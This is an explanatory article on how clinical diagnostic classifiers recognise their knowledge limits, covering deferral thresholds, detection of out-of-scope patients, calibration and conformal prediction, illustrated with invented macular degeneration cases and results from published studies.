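# Knowledge limits in clinical classifiers: when a diagnostic model should defer to the clinician and how its confidence threshold is chosen

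## What a knowledge limit is

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes a patient's data, such as a scan or a table of test results, and returns one label from a fixed list of diagnoses. Its knowledge limit is the point beyond which it should not give a label, because the case is out of scope or because its answer would be unreliable. It should instead pass such cases to a clinician, which is called deferral or abstention.

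In this invented example, a 74-year-old woman attends a clinic that uses a classifier for age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a slow and irreversible disease of the retina. The program sorts people into five stages, from 0 (healthy) to 4 (late disease). It uses data on age, eyesight, medicines, diet and genetic variants, but no retinal images. It is modelled on a real tool called CACTUS. In *CACTUS as a Reliable Tool for Early Classification of Age-related Macular Degeneration*, Gherardini, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) test that tool on data from 29,908 people in European eye studies. Many of those records have gaps. The woman's does too, because she hasn't had the genetic test and her diet questionnaire is blank. The program compares her record with its profile of each stage and scores stage 0 only slightly ahead of stage 2.

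The clinic can accept the program's label. If she actually has stage 2 disease, the label is a false negative, and she loses time in which changes to her diet and habits might have slowed the disease. If the program instead labeled a healthy woman as diseased, that would be a false positive, and the clinic might report or treat a disease she doesn't have. The program can also defer, but she would then need an appointment with an eye specialist, and demand for those already exceeds supply.

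The choice usually depends on a confidence score, a number the system attaches to a label to rank how far anyone should rely on it. The score need not be a probability. The CACTUS score, for example, measures how far the winning stage is ahead of the others on a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 80 does not mean that the label is right 80% of the time. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% are correct. The clinic accepts the machine label when the confidence score is at or above a set threshold, and the cases that reach the threshold are called the accepted cases.

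### The NIST principle

The phrase "knowledge limits" comes from work on explainable AI at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) requires that an explainable system give evidence or reasons for its output, that its users be able to understand them, and that they reflect how the system actually reached the output. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it "and when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output".

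"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" describes two ways a system can reach a knowledge limit, using the example of a program that names bird species. First, the query can lie outside the program's domain. If a user gives it a picture of an apple, a good response is that it can find no bird and so has no answer. Second, the program's confidence in its best answer can fall below an internal threshold. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurred for anyone to tell the species, the program should report that it found a bird but that the picture quality is too low to identify it.

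The woman with the half-empty record is like the blurred bird. A patient like the apple would be a man at the same clinic who is losing his sight to an inherited retinal disease. None of the five stages describes him, however complete his file is. His is an out-of-scope case, meaning a kind the model was not designed, trained or approved to handle.

NIST's first version of the principle, in a draft of August 2020, joined the two conditions with "or". A system was to operate only under its design conditions or when it reached sufficient confidence. The difference matters more than it looks. Under "or", meeting one condition is enough, so a macular model that labels the man "stage 4" with a score of 97 would comply, on the strength of its confidence alone. So would a model that stays within its scope and guesses. The "and" of the final report, from September 2021, rules out both. (The final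 report also describes the principle the other way round, as identifying cases outside the design or cases with unreliable answers. There "or" is correct: if a label needs both conditions, the failure of either one is a reason to withhold it.)

In a public comment on the draft, John S. Hyatt proposed a different fix for the sentence. He suggested that the design condition should always apply, and that the system should then either reach sufficient confidence or give a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty. He reasoned that people take calculated risks on imperfect knowledge all the time, and that a spread such as 50% for one answer and 25% for another can be more useful than no answer. NIST's final wording does not include this alternative. The suggestion still seems right for a clinic, and it is compatible with deferral. A program can withhold its label for the woman and report that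 stages 0 and 2 are nearly tied, so the specialist at least knows where to look.

Gherardini and colleagues attribute the idea of knowledge limits to a book chapter, *Principles of explainable artificial intelligence* (Guidotti, Monreale, Pedreschi and Giannotti, 2021), which surveyed existing proposals in the field and discussed its principles. But NIST's draft had set out the principle under that name the year before. The CACTUS paper's description of cases for which a model was "not designed or approved" also uses the same phrase as NIST's final report. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, pointed out in *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021) that researchers had long studied such limits, though seldom under this term and never as a single subfield.

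### Why the two limits need different remedies

Rachel Haga and Vickers, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, complained in their comments that NIST's draft cited no literature for its division of knowledge limits into two kinds, though such literature existed. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys research since 1970 on models that may decline to answer, and it also separates two types, ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines an ambiguous case as one in a region where the right label is itself unclear, and a novel case as one in a region where the model had little or no training data.

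The match with NIST's pair is close but not perfect, because approval is a legal matter as well as a statistical one. A manufacturer might train a model on adults and children but get approval for adults only. A child's record would then be out of scope even though it isn't novel. A test for unfamiliar data would not flag it, so the clinic also needs an explicit age rule.

For ambiguity, the standard rule is short. Write $\pi_i(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to diagnosis $i$ for patient $x$. The confidence score is the largest of these,

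$$r(x) = \max_i \pi_i(x),$$

and the clinic accepts the label if $r(x)$ is at least the threshold $t$. When the score falls short, the natural remedy is more evidence. A sharper photograph may settle the species of the bird, and a genetic test may separate stage 0 from stage 2. If no further test is worth having, a specialist can decide.

None of this helps with the apple because, as the Future of Life Institute explained in its comments, a typical classifier is built on the assumption that every input belongs to one of its training classes. The probabilities over five stages of AMD have to add up to 1 for any patient, so the most probable stage for the man with the inherited disease will get at least 0.2. It may get far more, since his poor eyesight could resemble late AMD much more than anything else on the list. Filling in the gaps in his record might raise the score further. The institute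 concluded that a score or probability on its own should not count as meeting the principle. An out-of-scope case needs a separate check on whether the model should label it at all, and then a clinician who knows about conditions that aren't on the model's list.

Thomas Boggs, of the contractor Leidos, thought that NIST had picked the wrong example for its second kind. He argued that a blurred picture shows an "information limit", because the input lacks information that anyone would need. His example of a knowledge limit was a clear picture of a bird species that the system had never learned. He wanted three categories, but NIST kept two. Under the definition of scope given above, the unlearned species belongs with the apple, because better pictures would not help. It is also much closer than the apple to the real danger in medicine, because people with other retinal diseases do come to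 eye clinics, and their records can look a lot like those of people with AMD.

Deferring to a clinician helps only if the clinician does better than the model, and clinicians have knowledge limits too. Phillips and colleagues reviewed psychological research and found that people, including experts, are generally poor at predicting their own accuracy and ability. They do better when asked how sure they are of a particular decision, where their confidence predicts accuracy better than chance, though sometimes only weakly.

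### How much confidence is enough

NIST's principle requires "sufficient" confidence but doesn't specify how much is sufficient. Gherardini and colleagues argue that no strict and universal definition is possible, because the answer depends on the application: the risk its users allow, the cost of gathering more information, and the cost of consulting other specialists. They also include trust in the system and the availability of other expertise, and call these criteria subjective.

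They assert this without demonstrating it. Their paper relates confidence to performance for different shares of the population, but it doesn't weigh the harm of a missed case against the burden of a referral, so it can't show that one threshold is better than another. The claim is still plausible. Suppose the model gives the woman's label a score of 60 wherever it is used. In a hospital with a retinal camera down the corridor, deferral takes perhaps twenty minutes, and there is little reason to rely on a middling score. In a rural clinic, where the nearest specialist may be a day's travel away and have a four-month wait, accepting the label could be the better choice, though perhaps not if nobody there would catch a mistake later.

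"Subjective" may go too far, though. Once a clinic has put figures on the harm of each kind of error and the price of a test or referral, and knows how often labels at each score are wrong, it can calculate the threshold that minimises expected loss. People can disagree about the figures, but those who accept them should arrive at the same threshold. If the claim is right, it rules out a single threshold that a manufacturer could set for every buyer.

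The claim also applies only to weak evidence. No stage of AMD is the right label for the man with the inherited disease, whatever specialists cost.

### Ten cases

Two numbers describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of all cases that are accepted. The accepted-case error rate, which the technical literature calls selective risk, is the share of accepted cases whose label is wrong. The table below uses ten invented patients to show how both change with the threshold. To keep the table small, the model has only two labels, "healthy" and "AMD".

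| Case | Confidence score | Machine label | What the patient has | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | AMD | AMD | right |
| 2 | 91 | healthy | healthy retina | right |
| 3 | 88 | AMD | inherited retinal disease (out of scope) | wrong |
| 4 | 82 | healthy | healthy retina | right |
| 5 | 76 | AMD | AMD | right |
| 6 | 67 | healthy | healthy retina | right |
| 7 | 61 | healthy | AMD | wrong |
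| 8 | 54 | AMD | AMD | right |
| 9 | 43 | AMD | healthy retina | wrong |
| 10 | 35 | healthy | AMD | wrong |

With no threshold, the clinic accepts all ten labels and four are wrong. Raising the threshold changes the figures as follows:

| Threshold | Accepted cases | Coverage | Wrong labels accepted | Accepted-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |
| 50 | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
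| 65 | 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 85 | 3 | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 90 | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% |

This is mostly the trade-off that *Classification with Reject Option* describes, in which a higher threshold means fewer errors but more deferrals. Researchers often plot errors against deferrals as an error-reject curve. Moving the threshold from 50 to 65 sends cases 7 and 8 to a clinician, which prevents one missed case of AMD but uses an appointment on a patient whose label was right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm of a missed case and the burden of an appointment, and the table includes neither.

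The error rate also counts all mistakes equally, so the false negative in case 7 and the false positive in case 9 each add one. It also does not show whether the model is failing one group of patients. Balanced accuracy helps with this by averaging the share of patients labelled correctly in each diagnostic class. Among the nine in-scope patients, the model correctly labels three of the five with AMD (60%) and three of the four healthy ones (75%), so its balanced accuracy is 67.5%. The measure matters most when one class dominates. In the data that Gherardini and colleagues used, 55% of people had no AMD. A program that called everybody healthy would label 55% of people correctly, but its balanced accuracy over the five stages would be 20%, no better than chance.

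The error rate goes up in the row for a threshold of 85 because case 3, which is labelled wrongly, scores higher than most of the correct labels. The stricter threshold therefore removes correct labels but keeps the wrong one. If a separate check had first flagged case 3 as out of scope and sent it to a clinician, a threshold of 65 would leave five accepted cases with no errors, for a coverage of 50%. Five cases are far too few to prove anything, since a model that was wrong 45% of the time would still get five in a row right about once in twenty tries. Without the check, the clinic can exclude case 3 only by setting the threshold above 88, which also excludes the correct labels of cases 4, 5 and 6. Even then, the next patient with a disease that is not on the list may well score 97.

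## Detecting cases the model was not built for

A clinic can screen for out-of-scope cases in three steps. First, someone writes down the conditions under which the model may give a label. Software then enforces every condition that a simple rule can check, such as a limit on the patient's age. Finally, a statistical detector estimates how far each remaining case lies from the model's training data. Most of the technical literature is about this last step, called out-of-distribution detection, although the earlier steps take less effort and are more reliable where they apply.

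### Conditions of use

A system can meet the NIST principle that Phillips and colleagues set out only if somebody has written down what it was designed and approved for. For the AMD classifier the list might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Condition | Entry | Can a rule check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 55 or over | Yes, from the date of birth |
| Data | Age, eyesight and medicines present; diet and genetics may be missing | Yes, by looking for empty fields |
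| Equipment | Genetic results from one named laboratory test | Yes, from the test code |
| Setting | Eye clinics, not screening of the general public | Mostly, from the referral |
| Diseases | Healthy retina or AMD, and no other retinal disease | Only if a clinician has already made the diagnosis |

The woman with the half-empty record passes all of these checks, so her problem is still weak evidence. The last row is the difficult one. A rule can exclude the man with the inherited retinal disease if the diagnosis is in his file, but in that case he has little need for the classifier. If nobody has diagnosed him yet, none of the rules will exclude him.

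Rules can check more when the input is a scan, because an image file usually has a header that records the scanner, the body part, the exposure settings and the patient's age. Software can compare each of these with the values the model was built for before the model runs. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict survival from scans, separates in-scope from out-of-scope scans by exposure time and X-ray tube current. Differences in these settings systematically shifted the model's output confidence, so a new setting on the machine could move a patient across the confidence threshold with no change in the patient. A permitted range for each setting is enough to catch this without a neural network, provided that the header is correct.

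Some checks need the image itself, such as those that approved retinal products already use to reject poor-quality photographs. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists other images that can enter a retinal photography workflow by accident, such as pictures of the outside of the eye, slit-lamp views and even chest X-rays. Because dedicated devices take most medical images under standard conditions, the study questions whether deep learning is worth its complexity for this job. Simpler methods may often be enough, since a few lines of code can detect that a chest X-ray has no colour.

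### How a classifier becomes confident about the wrong patient

Most neural networks turn their raw score $z_i$ for each diagnosis into a probability with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose that such a network sorts patients into the five stages of AMD. The man with the inherited disease gets the raw scores below.

| Stage | Raw score $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
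|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 6 | 403.43 | 97.2% |

The network gives stage 4 a probability of 97%, although none of its five labels is correct for this patient. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so subtracting 20 from every score would leave them unchanged. A patient who fits stage 4 badly, and the other stages even worse, can therefore get the same 97% as a textbook case.

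Being far from the training data can even raise the model's confidence. The raw scores are typically weighted sums of the network's internal features, so a patient whose features are twice as extreme may get scores about twice as large. Doubling the scores in the table raises the model's confidence in stage 4 to 99.96%.

A model can be more confident on unfamiliar cases than on the kind it was trained on. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. Its average confidence was 79% when it predicted a grasper in that kind of video, but 94% when it predicted one in videos of robotic kidney operations on pigs, which showed instruments it had never learned.

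Classifiers that don't use images can also give high confidence to cases they were not built for. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, studied classifiers that identify tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA. They collected 33 clinical samples of tumour types absent from the training data. A classifier gave 14 of them a confidence above 0.9, the clinical threshold. The team had chosen these samples because a classifier in clinical use had already got them wrong, so 14 in 33 is not an estimate of how often this happens, but it does show that a threshold of 0.9 can miss such cases.

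### The main detectors

Studies of detectors usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen out-of-scope case a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen in-scope one. It is given here as a percentage, so 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

The simplest detector flags a case when the classifier's maximum class probability is low. It needs only the classifier's output, but it can fail, as the softmax example shows. OpenMIBOOD compares 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets, using classifiers that identify surgical instruments, dividing cells in tumour tissue, and Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. On the out-of-scope images most similar to the training data, maximum class probability had an average AUROC of 53%, where 50% is chance.

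A different network design can make the maximum class probability better at detecting out-of-scope inputs. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* presents TRUECAM, which reads microscope slides of lung tumours and averages this probability over the small tiles of each slide. With a network designed to be less confident on inputs far from its training data, the average reached an AUROC of 96. It could catch 91.9% of the out-of-scope slides at a setting where 90% of the slides it flagged were out of scope. With the ordinary version of the network, no setting reached that 90%.

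*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a chest X-ray classifier that gives each of 15 labels a separate probability instead of using a softmax. The probabilities need not add up to 1, so an X-ray of a limb can score low on all of them. So can a healthy chest X-ray, unless "no finding" is one of the labels. The system therefore computes other scores, including a distance.

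Distance detectors look inside the network. Before it scores the diagnoses, a network turns each case into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, its internal features. The builder of the detector runs the training cases through the network and records the average features $\mu_c$ for each diagnosis $c$. The builder also estimates a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features vary and which of them rise and fall together. A new case $x$ with features $f(x)$ then gets its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest diagnosis:

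$$D^2(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c).$$

The clinic withholds the label if $D^2$ is above a chosen limit. The covariance matrix in $D^2$ helps detect unusual combinations of features. Take two features with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A case at (2, 2) follows the usual pattern and has a $D^2$ of about 4. A case at (2, −2) is just as far from the average by ordinary distance, but its $D^2$ is 80. When Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) left the correlations out of a detector of this kind in *CLASP*, its AUROC fell by about 7 points on both tumour slides and chest X-rays.

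The Mahalanobis distance requires access to the network's internals and enough cases to estimate the covariance matrix. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, had too few cases when they applied it to photographs of skin conditions. Their network had 512 features, so the average and the matrix for one condition contained 262,656 numbers, but some conditions had little more than 100 cases. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 68, compared with 72 for maximum class probability.

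Measuring the distance to the nearest training cases avoids this problem because it doesn't use the matrix. When Alom and colleagues gave brain tumours to a classifier for sarcomas (tumours of bone and soft tissue), the average distance to the five nearest training samples had an AUROC of 97, against 91 for Mahalanobis distance. Both figures may be too high, because the laboratories had used different models of methylation array for the two tumour collections, and a detector could have picked up that difference. The 33 clinical samples offer some reassurance, because most were run on the same array model as the sarcoma data and the study's best detector, which compares a sample with one typical direction for each tumour class, still had an AUROC of 97 to 98.

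Density and reconstruction models learn what ordinary inputs look like without using the classifier. A density model estimates how probable an input is. A reconstruction model tries to reproduce the input, and a large error is a warning that the input is unusual. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, trained an image generator on frontal chest X-rays only. Their method searches for the generator's best match to a new X-ray and applies a statistical test to the difference. It detected X-rays taken from the side with 97.5% accuracy and no false alarms. The approach needs no diagnostic labels, but it needs a second model, which can take a lot of tuning. It is also poorly suited to small lesions, because a lesion that changes 1% of the pixels barely changes the reconstruction error.

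The remaining option is to train the classifier with an explicit "other" class. Roy and colleagues (2022) had 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They used the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as the diagnoses and treated the other 199 conditions as out of scope. They put different rare conditions in the training, tuning and test sets, so none of the 65 rare conditions in the test set appeared in the other two.

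A single "other" class raised the AUROC from 72 to 76. Rare skin conditions have little in common, however, so the team then gave each of the 68 rare conditions in the training set a class of its own and added up the probabilities:

$$p(\text{other} \mid x) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{rare}} p(c \mid x).$$

They also gave the network some credit in training for recognising a case as rare even when it named the wrong rare condition. These changes brought the AUROC to 79, and combining five networks raised it to 83. The weight on this credit had to be chosen carefully, because at ten times the weight, accuracy on the common conditions dropped from 74% to 51%.

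How well an "other" class works depends on the range of examples it is trained on. Training on 17 rare conditions instead of 68 gave an AUROC of 73, hardly better than training on none, and the AUROC was still rising at 68 conditions. An eye clinic could train an "other" class on its records of other retinal diseases, and the model would then have a class for the man with the inherited disease.

### Wrong inputs, new scanners and unseen diseases

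Researchers often divide their test cases into "near" and "far". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), for example, a near case belongs to a class withheld from training, and a far case comes from another dataset, often another type of image. For a clinic, a more useful division is between the wrong kind of input, a changed scanner or population, and a disease absent from training.

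Islam and colleagues tested all three with chest X-rays, but used a change of population in place of a change of scanner. Their detector uses a vision-language model, a network trained on pairs of images and text. They tried two of these models, UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, and fitted the detector to X-rays that were either normal or showed pneumonia. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of in-scope X-rays that the detector flags when its limit is low enough to catch 95% of the out-of-scope images.

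| Out-of-scope images | AUROC, UniMedCLIP | False alarms | AUROC, BioMedCLIP | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| Children's chest X-rays | 99.9 | 0.2% | 96.0 | 21% |
| Chest X-rays with other findings | 66.4 | 85% | 57.3 | 95% |

Some classifiers still fail to detect the wrong kind of input, despite the good results in this table and for side-view X-rays. When Gutbrod and colleagues gave their surgical network pictures of bowel polyps and cataract operations, maximum class probability had an AUROC of 33, meaning that the irrelevant pictures usually got higher confidence than the relevant ones. The Mahalanobis distance from a late layer had an AUROC of 51, close to chance. Part of the reason is that the network had a class for "no instrument" and assigned it to the polyp pictures with high confidence, which may well have been correct.

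How well a change of scanner or population can be detected depends heavily on the detector. *PROTON* (2026) reports that detection of such changes with medical vision-language models was at chance level before its own method, which keeps updating a record of typical images as new ones arrive. In OpenMIBOOD, 23 of the 24 detectors scored between 48 and 61 when only the slide scanner changed. The other detector, which scored 99, measures the Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network, including early ones that respond to edges and colours. But its builders had to set the weight of each layer using examples of out-of-scope images, which a clinic may not have.

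It is also unclear how often a clinic wants this alarm. A model may work well on a new scanner, and then every flag wastes an appointment. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* criticises earlier research for mostly testing detectors on shifts that researchers had defined in advance and seldom on the cases a model gets wrong. The study used data from 73 sites in 8 countries to look for real failures of a program that outlines the liver. It found that setting a detector's threshold requires known failures as well as successes from the site where the model is used. Failures of a good model are rare and slow to find by hand, and they may have to be found again after the model is updated.

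Unseen diseases are the hard case, and the brain scans in Islam and colleagues' study suggest why some papers make them look easy to detect. The detector separated brains with tumours from healthy brains with an AUROC of 99.97, but the two groups of scans came from different collections, so any difference in scanner or processing would have helped. The chest X-rays offered much less of a shortcut because the in-scope and out-of-scope sets overlapped so much in origin that duplicates had to be removed. On those X-rays, the AUROC was 66.

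Gutbrod and colleagues saw the same pattern in their best detector. It was nearly perfect on tumour cells from another species, scanner and institution, but did far worse when only the cell type changed. Even the weaker scores may be too high, since the team tuned the detectors on images from the same out-of-scope collections it used for testing.

Detectors work best on children's X-rays and wrong body parts, which an age limit or a header check would often have caught. They do worst when an otherwise ordinary patient has a new disease, for which no such rule exists. Roy and colleagues' score of 83 on unseen skin conditions is among the better results for that problem, and it required many labelled examples of other rare conditions.

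### A midwifery assistant without a usable signal

Language models that answer clinical questions also have limits, even though they have no fixed list of diagnoses. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a research prototype for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. For each question, it retrieves three passages from a library of 87 guideline documents, and a small language model writes an answer from them. Even an ordinary midwifery question can be unanswerable from the library. In a set of clinical questions from Kenya, Ren found that 3.5% had no relevant passage anywhere in the library and 10.6% had no complete and specific one.

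Low similarity between the question and the passages is a weak warning sign. Similarity separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 72, below the 80 that Ren took as the minimum for a usable cutoff. The best passage's lead over the others had an AUROC of 57. The loosest cutoff tested kept 90% of the relevant passages, but only 26% of the passages it kept were relevant. The strictest raised that share to 41% but discarded three-quarters of the relevant passages.

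Similarity mostly measures topic, which seems to be the problem. A question about treating hyperemesis gravidarum (severe vomiting in pregnancy) retrieved a definition of the condition, a student exercise about it and a passage that recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one. The library also had a section that named drugs, which came up when the same question mentioned "severe nausea" instead.

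Ren also tested whether similarity could predict if the passages would improve an answer or make it worse. Over 300 questions the AUROC was 50, no better than chance, although this test used a different language model and prompt from the final version. None of the signals Ren tried, including a check on the answer itself, distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Ren thinks a usable signal would probably have to come from the language model, for instance from how consistent its answers are, but has not built one.

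The final prompt instead instructs the assistant never to decline a clinical question, but to give first steps and then advise referral where appropriate. This is because, with the earlier prompt, 33% of answers to the Kenyan questions told nurses to see a doctor and little else. The new prompt cut that to 3% and doubled the share of key facts in the answers, but potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. Another language model graded the answers, and no nurse-midwife has yet used the system in a field test.

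### False alarms when 1% of cases are out of scope

A clinic can't tell from an AUROC alone how many of its alarms will be real, because that also depends on how common out-of-scope cases are. Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 cases, 100 of them out of scope. The first row below uses invented figures for a good detector. The other two use the false-alarm rates that Islam and colleagues measured with UniMedCLIP.

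| Detector | Out-of-scope cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false-alarm rate | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 16% |
| Children's X-rays (0.17%) | 95 of 100 | 17 of 9,900 | 85% |
| Unseen findings (85%) | 95 of 100 | 8,415 of 9,900 | 1.1% |

Even the good detector sends about five in-scope patients to a clinician for every out-of-scope patient. The detector for unseen findings gives no label to 85% of all patients, and picking patients at random would work almost as well.

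TRUECAM's alarms also become less reliable when out-of-scope slides are rare. In a test set assembled by researchers, 90% of its alarms were correct. If half of the slides in that set were out of scope, the detector wrongly flagged about 10% of the in-scope slides. If only 1% of slides were out of scope, about 8% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Out-of-scope cases are frequent in some settings. In the skin data of Roy and colleagues, conditions outside the 26 common ones made up about 20% of cases. At that rate, 83% of alarms from the detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would be correct. The same software could therefore be useful there but a nuisance in a clinic where such cases are rare.

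When good rules screen cases first, a smaller share of the detector's alarms are real. If age limits and header checks remove 60 of the 100 out-of-scope cases, the detector can catch at most 40, but it still raises its 495 false alarms. If it catches 38, 7% of its alarms are real. It would probably catch fewer, because most of the remaining cases would be people like the man with the inherited disease.

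## Measuring confidence in a diagnosis

Once a case has passed the scope checks, the clinic uses the confidence score to decide how far to trust the label. A usable score must rank cases so that wrong labels tend to score lower than right ones. If the clinic also wants to weigh the harm of an error against the price of an appointment, the score must be calibrated, because that comparison depends on the actual chance that a label is wrong.

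AUROC can also measure ranking here, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten invented cases in the first section have six correct labels and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct label scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 79%. Leaving out case 3, the out-of-scope patient with a score of 88, raises it to 94% (17 of 18 pairs).

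A score can be calibrated without ranking cases. In the CACTUS data, 55% of people have no AMD, so a program that calls everyone healthy with 55% confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide whom to refer. Conversely, squaring a calibrated score keeps the cases in the same order, but 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.25, so the numbers no longer match how often the labels are right. A clinic that only wants to refer its least certain fifth of patients could still use the squared score.

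### Calibration error

To measure calibration, a researcher sorts a model's labels into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that were right. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented patients and a model that chooses between two labels, "healthy" and "AMD". With two labels, the chosen label's probability can't fall below 50%, so five bins cover the whole range.

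| Confidence | Labels | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 58% | 7 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 72% | 13 points |
| 90–100% | 400 | 96% | 86% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels $n_b$ in each bin:

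$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

The expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy weighted by each bin's share of patients, is 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 13 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.6 points. The model is overconfident in every bin, and the top bin matters most to a clinic that accepts only confident labels. At 96% confidence, 16 of the 400 labels in that bin should be wrong, but 56 are.

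ECE ignores ranking, so the program that calls everybody healthy would score a perfect zero. The Brier score covers both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, and it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how far the share of right labels in each bin is from the overall share, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right labels. In the table, 72.8% of labels are right, and the Brier score is 0.010 − 0.015 + 0.198 = 0.193. If the model had given every label a confidence of 72.8%, it would have scored 0.198. Its ranking lowers that score by 0.015, but its overconfidence adds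 back 0.010, about two-thirds of the gain.

### Recalibration and ensembles

Overconfidence of this kind is fairly easy to repair. The builder runs the model on labelled patients not used in training and replaces each confidence with how often predictions at that confidence were correct, so that 96% becomes 86%. Temperature scaling, a smoother method, divides the raw scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax. The builder picks the $T$ that gives the best probabilities on the held-out patients. The man with the inherited disease had raw scores of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 6, which gave stage 4 a probability of 97%. With $T = 2$, that drops to 77%.

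After recalibration, the patient's label is still stage 4, which is wrong. Recalibration corrects the average confidence over patients like those in the held-out set, and he isn't like them. It also can't fix a poor ranking of cases. For example, temperature scaling with two labels keeps the cases in the same order.

Recalibration is only as reliable as the held-out data used to fit it. In the second bin of the table, the model was right in 58 of 100 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 68%. Venn-ABERS prediction shows this uncertainty by fitting the recalibration twice, once as if the new patient had the disease and once as if not, and reporting both probabilities. When the two are far apart, the held-out data provide little evidence about patients like this one. Pereira, Madeira and colleagues (2020) studied this method and conformal prediction for prognosis in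 people with mild cognitive impairment, because most prognostic models did not give the risk of error for individual patients.

An ensemble produces a better confidence score by averaging the probabilities of several networks, each trained from a different random starting point. If three networks give stage 4 probabilities of 97%, 60% and 35%, the average is 64%, so their disagreement lowers the confidence. Roy and colleagues' detector of unseen skin conditions achieved its best result by combining five networks. But networks trained on the same patients have the same gaps in their training data, so they can all be confident about the same wrong label.

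### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one label with a probability, along with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one.

The builder first chooses a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly a patient fits a given diagnosis. One option is the patient's average distance to the five nearest training patients with that diagnosis.

The second step is to try each label in turn. Suppose that the clinic has 99 further patients with known diagnoses, and has computed the nonconformity score $\alpha_i$ of each for his or her true diagnosis. For a new patient and a candidate label $y$, the p-value is the share of patients, counting the new one, who are at least as strange:

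$$p(y) = \frac{\bigl|\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}(y)\}\bigr| + 1}{n + 1}.$$

If 61 of the 99 are at least as strange as the new patient would be with AMD, $p(\text{AMD})$ is 62/100, or 0.62. A small p-value means the label fits badly.

In the last step, the clinic picks an error rate it can tolerate, say 10%, and keeps every label whose p-value is above 0.10. The table shows three invented patients.

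| Patient | p(healthy) | p(AMD) | Set at the 90% level | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AMD | 0.03 | 0.62 | AMD | 97% | 62% |
| Woman with the half-empty record | 0.45 | 0.38 | healthy, AMD | 62% | 45% |
| Man with the inherited disease | 0.02 | 0.04 | empty | 98% | 4% |

The last two columns summarise the p-values. "Confidence" in this method is 1 minus the second-largest p-value, so it is high when every label but one fits badly. "Credibility" is the largest p-value, which is low when even the best label fits badly. The man's case shows why a clinic needs both. His confidence is higher than the typical AMD patient's because "healthy" is nearly impossible for him, but his credibility is only 4%. The two numbers correspond roughly to the two knowledge limits. Low confidence suggests weak evidence, and low credibility suggests that the case may be out of scope.

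This depends on the nonconformity score, though. If the builder had used 1 minus the softmax probability, a patient given a 97% probability of stage 4 would have seemed typical of stage 4, and the prediction's credibility would have been high.

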